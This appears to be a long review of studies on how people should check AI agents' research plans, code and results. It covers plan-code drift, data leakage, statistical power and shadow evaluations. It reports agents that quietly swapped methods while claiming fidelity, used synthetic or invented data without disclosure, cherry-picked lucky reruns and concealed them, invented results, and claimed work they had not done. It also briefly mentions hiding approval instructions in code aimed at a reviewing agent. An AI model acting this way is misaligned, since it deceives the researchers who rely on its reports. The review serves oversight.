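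Results from *PaperClaw* (2026), a newer system, suggest that guidance matters most when an agent gets stuck. An autonomous run and a guided run both scored 7.0, while another autonomous run that stalled before producing any measurements scored 3.0. The evidence is weak because the guided and autonomous runs covered different topics.

In November 2026 Felder and colleagues published a more controlled study of plan review, though with ordinary software. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one in Waypoint and one in the normal planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Waypoint lets developers comment on individual parts of a plan, reject assumptions and add acceptance criteria. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without further human help.

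With Waypoint, developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the normal mode, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times, compared with 7. Review and revision averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 in the normal mode. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 requests that the researchers could trace from Waypoint plans into the code, and 11 of 18 from the normal plans. Waypoint also gave the agents different instructions for coding and recording evidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to better review alone.

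All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, but so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan, so the tests couldn't measure any benefit from planning. They didn't cover the user interface, and one implementation passed despite omitting the planned web and mobile changes. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but their scores on a comprehension quiz were not significantly different. Greater confidence in a plan is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer understands it better.

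There is better evidence that the plan itself affects an agent's work. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs under eight planning conditions. Agents fixed more bugs when told to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, repair it and validate the repair than when they had no plan. A poor plan was worse than none, and adding sensible steps early in the plan sometimes reduced performance. Repeating the standard plan every five steps kept agents closer to it and improved results. However, the plans were fixed instructions that no person revised for a particular task.

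In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of everyday tasks, user involvement helped repair imperfect plans but made plans worse in some tasks. Researchers therefore can't assume that human feedback will improve a plan, especially feedback from someone who doesn't know the field.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a specialist's feedback on a plan for research code. An experiment could do so by giving the same agent the same research questions and randomly choosing which plans a specialist corrects before the code is written. Nobody would intervene after that, and other specialists would grade the code and claims without knowing which plans had been corrected. A third group, in which the specialist spends the same amount of time reviewing the finished code instead, would show whether that time is better spent on the plan or the code.

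## Reviewing the final code

In final code review, a person inspects the finished code before anyone uses its results. An agent may not follow even a good plan, and Ho often had to correct the Aether.jl code at review despite careful design work. The reviewer compares the code with the plan, traces the data from its source to the reported number, and looks for errors that would produce believable but wrong results. The reviewer then runs the code on a case with a known answer and repeats the main experiment at a larger scale. This order saves time because a larger run is wasted if the code tested the wrong method.

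### Comparing the code with the plan

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked Claude Code to write evaluations of 20 AI agents, including a career adviser and a trip planner. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan and then the code. Its 1,031-line plan for the career adviser called for a subject expert to rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the code checked the answers for certain keywords instead. For the trip planner, the code counted matches with a list of 30 action verbs, so the sentence "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

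Zhou and colleagues call this plan-code drift. It is hard to notice from the output, because the program runs without errors and gives every answer a score. When Claude planned first, its code used keyword counting for 15 of the 20 agents, compared with 7 when it had the same information but wrote the code without planning. Planning had some benefit, since the planned versions also used an LLM judge more often (for 14 agents, against 9). Keyword counting fell to 4 agents when Claude used EvalAgent, a system the researchers built to give it detailed guidance on designing evaluations.

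The planned versions also contained a lot of unused code. For 15 of the 20 agents, Claude wrote test files that never ran, and for 11 it wrote a report generator that was never used. A reviewer therefore has to find the code that implements each item in the plan and confirm that the program runs it to produce the reported result, since a function with the right name is little evidence of that.

Another model can help with this comparison, but it may not be reliable. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of evaluations, it agreed with the majority of three human experts about which was better overall in 39 of 40 cases, but about which followed its plan more faithfully in only 24. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the question being subjective.

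Drift can also begin when the planned method turns out to be slow or difficult. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts, three of which failed, to take a machine-learning idea from plan to paper with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the programs.

One of the failed projects was meant to combine a learned model of an unpredictable environment with a tree search, which compares possible sequences of actions before choosing one. The search code handled one situation at a time, but the training code sent it batches, and less than 1% of the training finished in an hour. After the job hit its time limit, Claude Code replaced the tree search with actor-critic, a standard training method. It wrote that this preserved the project's core idea, although the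 tree search was half of what the project was meant to test. In this case, an automated evaluator flagged that the method's name no longer described the code.

In another project, the agent admitted the drift in a comment, describing the program as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation" of the plan. A one-minute search of the code for words like "skeleton", "simplified", "dummy", "mock" and "fallback" would find admissions like this.

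The agents were less candid in their summaries. One summary reported that a new method matched the baseline, although the program had received only a dummy reward signal. Trehan and Chopra found that the evaluating agent had relied on report files written during the experiment, and they recommend checking the raw logs instead. Even in the successful project, which led to a paper at a conference for AI-written research, no agent flagged a set of meaningless outputs until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra tried each idea only once or twice, with models that are now more than a year old, so their account is better evidence of how drift happens than of how often it happens.

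### Tracing the data

Code can follow the plan and still read the wrong file. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) gave Claude Code papers from eleven fields and asked it to reproduce a result from each and then beat it. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven experiments, each within a working day. During this work, however, it misidentified dataset files and used a synthetic dataset, and it never flagged that anything needed checking. The results looked plausible, so it was up to the researcher to question them. The instructions had asked only for better performance, not for checks on the data.

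In one experiment, on network security, the original paper's simulator was proprietary, so Claude Code used a simplified substitute, with 50 test networks instead of 200. The reported rate of successful defense more than doubled. However, this compares the new method in the substitute simulator with the old method in the original one, so some of the gain may come from the change of simulator. Suwannik didn't audit the code line by line or run it outside Claude Code, and describes all eleven results as preliminary.

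Systems that write whole papers can change the data without disclosing it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist on an invented task, classifying strings of colored shapes, so that the models could not have seen it in training. Both systems occasionally made up their own datasets or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also used test results to decide which experiments to report, which makes the reported scores too high.

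Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for methodological flaws in the systems' work. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing. Accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code, so the reviewer needs those files too.

To trace the data, the reviewer confirms where the source file came from and then notes how many records remain after each step, up to the reported number. Every drop needs an explanation. Suppose the recorded traffic in the routing project contains 10,000 requests. Under the old rule, all of them finish, in an average of 40 seconds. Under the new rule, 9,700 finish in an average of 36 seconds, and 300 are still waiting when the simulation ends. The script averages only the finished requests, so it reports a 10% improvement. If each of the other 300 had already waited at least 200 seconds, the true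 average under the new rule is at least

$$\frac{9{,}700 \times 36 + 300 \times 200}{10{,}000} \approx 40.9 \text{ seconds},$$

which is slower than the old rule. A unit test that checks whether every request reaches exactly one server would still pass.

### Faults that give believable results

Some faults remove no records but still make a result look better than it is. The best known is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training. The test is supposed to measure how well the model handles unseen data, so leakage inflates the score.

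Suppose, for example, that the training values are 2, 4 and 6, and the test value is 20. Programs often center their data by subtracting the mean before training. The correct method is to subtract the training mean, 4, which turns the training values into −2, 0 and 2 and the test value into 16. If the code subtracts the mean of all four numbers, 8, the training values become −6, −4 and −2, and the test value becomes 12. The training values now depend on the test value, and would be −11, −9 and −7 if it were 40.

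Ordinary tests pass because the program runs, the arrays are the right size, and no example appears in both sets. If a test checked that the centered data average zero, the faulty version would pass because its four values average zero, and the correct version would fail because its values average 4.

Leakage from centering often makes little difference to the score, but other kinds can make a useless model look good. Suppose a forecasting program cuts a long series of hourly readings into 24-hour windows, each starting one hour after the last, and randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training. Neighboring windows share 23 of their 24 readings. About $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$ of test windows will have at least one of their two neighbors in the training set, so the model can score well by memorizing near-copies, which a check for identical examples would miss.

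The routing project could have a similar fault. The recorded traffic includes the length of each answer, which a real router can't know when a request arrives. A rule that uses this field could do very well in the simulator but couldn't run on live servers.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a tool that searches Python code for faults like these. Claude models prepared 66 questions, such as whether the code computes its scaling statistics before splitting the data. A small language model on a single workstation GPU answers all of them for each file in 1 to 2.5 minutes. In one published program, the tool found that the user could set a random seed but the code never applied it, so two runs with the same seed could split the data differently.

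The table shows the tool's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of real faults it found). The notebooks come from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions.

| Code checked | Precision | Recall | Who decided what was a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks: leakage in preprocessing, such as scaling | 65% | 100% | People |
| Notebooks: repeated use of the same test data | 80% | 18% | People |
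| 50 generated programs with 148 planted faults | 58% | 85% | A language model |
| Code from 38 papers, also used to improve the questions | 62% | Not measured | A language model |
| Code from 35 other papers | 54% | Not measured | A language model |

At these rates, if a set of notebooks contained 50 cases of repeated testing, the tool would raise about 11 alarms. Nine would be correct, and it would miss 41 cases. The tool found none of the overlap leaks (the kind in the forecasting example) in the notebooks, but it found one in a published forecasting program.

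The tool is least precise on the most serious faults. In the code from the 38 papers, only 5 of its 21 "critical" alarms, which include those for leakage, were correct, compared with about 69% of the less serious alarms. It reads one file at a time, so it can miss a leak that involves several files. It is still worth running before a person reads the code, because it found at least one confirmed fault in 24 of the 32 papers that had suitable files, and false alarms usually take little time to dismiss. A report with no alarms is weak evidence that the code is free of faults, especially leakage.

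### Known answers and larger samples

After reading the code, the reviewer should run it on a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose two servers each handle one request at a time, and three requests arrive together, each needing 10 seconds of work. Two finish after 10 seconds and the third after 20, so the average completion time is 13.3 seconds. If the simulator gives 10, it is not making the third request wait for a free server.

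Reviewers can also test the comparison by entering the old rule twice, under two names. Any consistent difference between the two entries must come from the comparison itself, for example because one gets more tuning or easier traffic.

A broader check is to compare the code's results with published ones, which helps only if someone acts on a mismatch. Trehan and Chopra report that their agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below established results, so beating it would have been no evidence for the hypothesis.

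The last step is to repeat the main result with more samples, which can change it substantially. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from an early Allen Institute for AI research agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent made five attempts at each of 50 ideas about AI agents and virtual environments, and flagged 19 of the ideas as possible discoveries.

Three outside researchers read the papers the agent had written, but not its code. At least two of the three judged 13 of the 19 discoveries to be minimally sound and at least incrementally new. One of the study's authors then read the code and logs, reran the experiments with more samples, and rejected 7 of the 13, leaving 6.

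Three of the six that the outside reviewers had turned down compared a new method only with a very simple baseline, such as random actions. Of the other three, one had no clear purpose, one had an outcome that the code fixed in advance, and one gave too few details to evaluate.

The internal review found different problems in the seven discoveries it rejected. Three effects disappeared with more samples. In a fourth case, the paper reported that an agent did better when it checked its graph of facts before using it, but in the code neither that agent nor the baseline used the graph, and both picked actions at random. The other three discoveries had an overly simple benchmark, a partly hard-coded agent and a weak baseline. The internal review rejected four of the eight discoveries that the outside reviewers had unanimously approved for both soundness and novelty.

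Larger samples were important here because the agent had flagged an idea if even one of its five runs looked interesting. If none of the 50 ideas had a real effect, and each run had a 5% chance of showing one by luck, then $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of the ideas, or about 11, would have at least one lucky run. Only 41% of the agent's runs finished successfully, which would reduce the number to about five, but that is still large compared with 19.

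The size of the new run matters too. With 30 trials of each method and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a 15-point lead could easily be chance. With 480 trials of each, the standard error is about 3 points.

Jansen and colleagues still call the six survivors "candidate discoveries" because they feared they had missed code that didn't do what the paper described. Such code is hard to find because it often implements part of the claimed method, and the fault may be in only one or a few lines of a program that averaged 506 lines. They also worried that experiments this small, at about $4 each, would detect only the largest real effects. The model is now old and only one person did the internal review, so the share rejected is weak evidence about current agents.

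### Whether people still need to read the code

A review like this takes a lot of a specialist's time, and some researchers think it is no longer worth it. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can do everything human review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within a team. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and earlier studies found that their comments are mostly about style and small improvements, and rarely about deep bugs.

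Monperrus also argues that having people approve agent-written code is a mistake. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error in them, and a busy reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Agents also write faster than people can read, so the queue grows and reviews get more superficial. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the code instead and call in a person only when it is uncertain or the change is risky.

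Monperrus discusses several of the obvious objections to having agents review code. A reviewing agent may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code. Using several models, or a specialized one for security, could reduce this. Someone could also hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and there is no complete defense against that yet.

Monperrus's evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper reports no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench scores, which count patches that pass tests, although maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of such patches. Monperrus also exempts code whose correctness depends on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". This exception covers a lot of research code, because specialists apply many of their criteria from memory.

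The case for not reading the code is strongest when there is something reliable to compare it with. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a million lines of code that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months until it ran reliably on millions of developers' machines. The AI was translating a program from one programming language to another, so it could compare the new version with the old one. Dix thinks AI can produce highly complex software this way whenever people can build a verification system and direct the AI properly.

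The opposing view is that improving code based only on its outcomes is inadequate for research. Repeated testing removes only the errors that affect a test result or a judge's rating. Researchers also tend to look for a bug when a result is disappointing and to accept a result they had hoped for, so false positives are more likely to go uncorrected.

In the routing project, for example, a search that used the faulty averaging script would keep favoring rules that leave slow requests unfinished. A translated program is easier to check than a new experiment, which usually has no original whose output would differ if there were an error. Still, understanding the code doesn't guarantee a correct result, and reading all of it gets harder as agents write more.

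Measurement can settle part of this dispute, because agents that can replace human reviewers should find most of what those reviewers find. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 234 issues that people raised in 184 proposed changes to open-source software. Each issue has a test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. A review tool comments on the change, and a coding agent revises the code based on those comments. If the test then passes, the tool gets credit for the issue.

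| Review tool | Comments per change | Share of human-found issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | | 41.5% |

None of the tools led to a fix for 137 of the 234 issues. They did best on robustness and functional correctness, and poorly on design and documentation, which often depend on knowing the project. In research, the closest equivalent to this project knowledge may be knowing which baseline is fair or what a simulator leaves out.

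The benchmark probably underestimates how many problems the tools detected. In one case, a reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code flagged the same problem but suggested a higher limit, so it failed the test. About 82% of the tests check the code's text or structure in this way. On the 42 tests that run the code, three of the tools scored 38.1% and Devin scored 31.0%.

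The comparison also favors people because it includes only issues that a person had found. The tools found other problems, and two annotators who checked 92 of the tools' comments considered 77 useful. The benchmark covers general software rather than research code, and newer models may do better.

These results suggest that agents can't yet replace human reviewers, but they don't show that people must read every line. In the CodeScientist study, someone had to read the code to discover that the agents never used the graph. The three effects that disappeared with more samples were found through reruns, which an agent could do without anyone reading the code. A specialist with limited time could therefore have several tools comment first, leave the larger reruns to an agent, and concentrate on the lines that determine the reported number, which load, filter and split the data, run the baseline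 and compute the score.

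## Judging whether the results answer the research question

The routing study can fail to answer its research question even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the code. The simulator may model memory, every request may count toward the average, and a larger rerun may give the same improvement, but the data are unsuitable if the question is about bursts of traffic and the recorded traffic was steady. If the agent compared its rule only with the shortest-queue rule, it may have missed a simpler rule that does just as well. Outside reviewers rejected several of CodeScientist's discoveries for a similar reason. Evidence from four language-model servers also wouldn't support a claim about such servers in general.

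Too little statistical power is harder to notice. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Suppose the new rule truly saves 4 seconds per request, and the average completion time varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level, the number of hours of traffic needed for each rule is about

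$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 10^2}{4^2} = 98,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the true saving. (Running both rules on the same hours would reduce the number, because a busy hour slows both.) With only five hours for each rule, the power is about 10%. An agent that ran this small test, saw no significant difference and dropped the rule would probably be discarding a good idea, and no bug in the code would be to blame.

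### Giving an agent an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 10, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, which tests the whole of an agent's research. An agent is given the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

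Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call Personas, is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, TabPFN, is about models that predict from tables of data after reading some labeled examples. These models become less accurate, without any warning, when new data differ from the examples. The task was to design an alarm that sounds only when accuracy drops, and to show why it works for this kind of model in particular.

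A separate agent worked on each question, using Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an agent program that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 in API credits, additional GPU credits, web access and five days, which the researchers extended to six. The researchers also patched a bug in OpenClaw and asked for more readable drafts, but the agents did the rest of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it.

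The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

Bad code and dishonesty don't explain these scores. Kirgis and colleagues read all the code the agents had committed and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents, the helper agents that each main agent could start, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The Personas agent produced a minor result that interested its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute. Training a model on harmful answers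 can make it misbehave more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

### Five failures in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable study needs. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after seeing some basic positive results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It also hand-picked the five traits in its main experiments, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Because it had trained the model on text typical of those traits, a high count might mean only that the model had picked up the vocabulary.

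When an idea failed, the agents usually narrowed the claim instead of designing a better test. The Personas agent tried to show that its traits carried over to behavior it hadn't trained. An early test found no effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used its computing time to confirm the negative finding on larger models. Africa noticed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

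The agents also rarely started over. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it argued that no alarm of the requested kind could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, as it often did for other jobs.

Neither agent made good use of its budget, although both could check their spending and the time at any moment. The Personas agent used just over a third of its API credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

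The agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. They acknowledged the rules on how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review. One agent never used its $60 credit for the best of the AI reviewing tools.

### What the agents did with criticism

Each agent could send drafts to a subagent that received only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' objections.

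| Expert's objection | AI reviewer's version |
|---|---|
| Personas: the traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas: the measure is "potentially circular" | It is unclear how a fixed word list can separate verbosity from topic |
| TabPFN: the general conclusion is "a huge leap" | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is "no advantage" |
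| TabPFN: there is no original positive contribution | The paper "largely confirms an existing prior" |

The agents acted on some of the criticism. After an early review scored the Personas paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. One gave a rival method the same training budget, a fair comparison the paper had lacked, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. But when reviewers criticized the basic design, the agents kept the data and methods, and mostly added caveats and narrowed their wording until they had accurately described the paper's weaknesses. The caveats also made the papers harder to read, and Africa complained that the hedging obscured what the agent had done.

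Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal objections next to minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The reviews were also too mild, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. When outside tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, the Stanford reviewer. Zhang and colleagues found that its scores barely separated good papers from bad.

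Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may now be better at judging research than at producing it. Their experiment can't establish this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Tests by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott provide better evidence that AI can find specific errors. A specialist can therefore let an AI reviewer draft the objections, pick out the one or two that would invalidate the paper, and ask what the agent changed in the study to answer them, since adding a sentence to the limitations section doesn't resolve an objection about the data.

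### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both require new ideas in machine learning. Agents might do better on questions that need less invention. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the failures were consistent across all five of their runs, including two earlier pilots on the same papers. Other evaluations are consistent with this, though they measure different things. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, none of 135 AI-generated papers in a December 2026 study met all the criteria scientists had set.

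Reviewer bias is a more serious worry. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", and that kind of preference could lower a score unfairly. However, the AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend and raised many of the same objections. Anyone can also check some of the faults, such as the page count or the absence of real data from a comparison. These faults support a rejection better than the exact scores. A future study could reduce the bias by adding specialists who know the field but haven't worked on the question, and by mixing in human-written papers.

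The core team also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. Partly to record other expectations, they surveyed twelve coauthors before the runs. The median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic about the engineering.

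OpenClaw might have held the agents back. Its bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent found a real dataset whose distribution had shifted, which was a clear improvement, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone caused the failures, but it is weaker evidence than the main runs because the researchers spent less time adapting the software and don't report expert scores for it.

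The design may also have encouraged the TabPFN agent's failure. The agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, so a negative result may have been the easiest way for that agent to meet the requirement. A real project should give the agent that option.

### Inventing a training method

The shadow evaluations had no single score for the agents to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a test that did. Two agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. In October 2026, Owen and Bye (2026) summarized the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen (2026) described it at greater length under the same title.

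The standard for comparison was a recently published method that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces the method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In the usual training for code and mathematics, a model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages, which give the model more detail about what went wrong.

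Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, only 15% remained. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had copied. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a method's score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.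 Both agents also described their new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the work they had built on.

Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their logs, possibly because their agents had to satisfy a reviewer who rewarded candor, while Epoch's had to raise a number. Either way, the transcript is better evidence than the write-up. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files and compared their reports with their transcripts. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user.

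Newer models did better on Epoch's task, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never credited the method, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was still difficult, as was coming up with a new one.

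This is one task, and SDPO is a demanding standard because it had already succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method would probably fall short of it too. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports a similar limit in its own experiments, where agents built on models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol combined known ingredients but produced no fundamentally new method. The models are improving quickly, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

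### Questions to ask about a claim

The TabPFN agent's paper is a useful test case because Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded it, explained his objections in detail. The agent's three main claims were that some harmful changes in the data are impossible to detect, that signals from inside the model are no better than general methods at detecting the rest, and that a simple test using only the model's predictions beats two established detectors, Detectron and D3M.

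1. Does the claim answer the original question? The task asked for an alarm that works because of how these models are built. The agent's test uses only predictions, so it would work equally well with many other kinds of model. It might be useful, but it answers a different question.

2. Did the claim need an experiment? The "impossible" changes are those where the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers differ. The alarm sees only the inputs, so it has nothing to detect. The claim is true, but it follows from the definition and isn't a discovery.

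3. Are the data the kind that the claim is about? The agent mostly tested artificial changes to its datasets. On these, its test scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data that had really shifted, it scored 0.60, and the agent didn't compare it with Detectron or D3M there. Nguyen asked for more real datasets.

4. Could the experiment have found the effect if it existed? The agent tried six internal signals and concluded that none could help. Even if 39% of all possible signals worked, six chosen at random would all fail about 5% of the time, since $0.61^6 \approx 0.05$. The agent didn't choose at random, but six failures still leave plenty of room for a signal that works. It could also have planted a signal known to work, to check that its experiments would detect one.

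5. Is the comparison fair? The agent wrote its own version of D3M although the original code is public. If its version is weaker, the new test will look better than it is. Nguyen asked the agent to check its version against the original.

6. Is the result new? Nguyen couldn't tell which detector had produced one of the main tables, because the text described one procedure and the appendix another. By his reading, one was identical to a published method and the other was part of a different one. He wanted the agent to present the result as a finding about an existing baseline.

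7. What is the widest claim that the evidence supports? Here it would be roughly that six internal signals did not beat simpler methods on the datasets tested, most of which had artificial shifts.

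## Deciding how much human oversight to give

Few specialists have time to correct the plan, test the simulator and read the code for every result an agent produces, so they have to choose which results to check this closely. The most direct evidence on what people add comes from a randomized trial in quantitative social science, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published study from its data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two further checks on the findings.

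Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them, in minutes | 82 | 93 | 180 |
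| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly constructed variable. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either other group, but the differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

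The AI-led result is mostly of historical interest. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, with a person passing files back and forth. Brodeur and colleagues consider 37% a lower bound for a properly built system. Agents have since rerun every study in the corrected CORE-Bench Hard, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's best checker found 99% of known errors.

The gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams may last longer, because it depends on both the model and how people behave when they have help. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams were no faster than the human-only teams. They may also have read less of the code themselves, although the trial can't show this. The size of the gap is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.049 before adjusting for differences between the teams and 0.006 after, and human-only teams using the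 statistics program Stata found more major errors than all the other groups.

The teams overlooked 85% of the known errors on average, and the adjusted estimates imply that human-only teams overlooked nearly 80%. The teams had two other tasks to finish in the same seven hours, but human review clearly can't guarantee that code is sound.

### Work that needed little human input

Agents need the least supervision when a program can check each answer completely. Ding and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples, two program searches guided by an automatic evaluator. If the task is to place as many points as possible on a grid with no three in a line, a short program can test every set of three points, so nobody has to follow the model's reasoning. Someone still has to choose the problem and make sure the evaluator is correct. The evaluator in the A-GREEMENT search did not catch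 the doubled requests.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) describes a system that also chooses its own question. A person sets the area in a sentence or two, in this case societal problems that open data could help with. The research agent, built on GPT-6.1 Sol, then proposes questions, picks one, runs the study and writes the paper. In five consecutive runs, it wrote 77 candidate questions and finished five papers, four of which used satellite data to study topics such as tree cover and wetlands. Each draft took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, and nobody advised the agent on the research.

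AI models did all the checking:

| Checker | What it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Five candidate questions per run, with outlines of the methods | Changed how the agent measured or compared things in every run, but never which question it chose |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The first draft, code and records | Reran the studies, reproduced the reported numbers and raised 40 problems |
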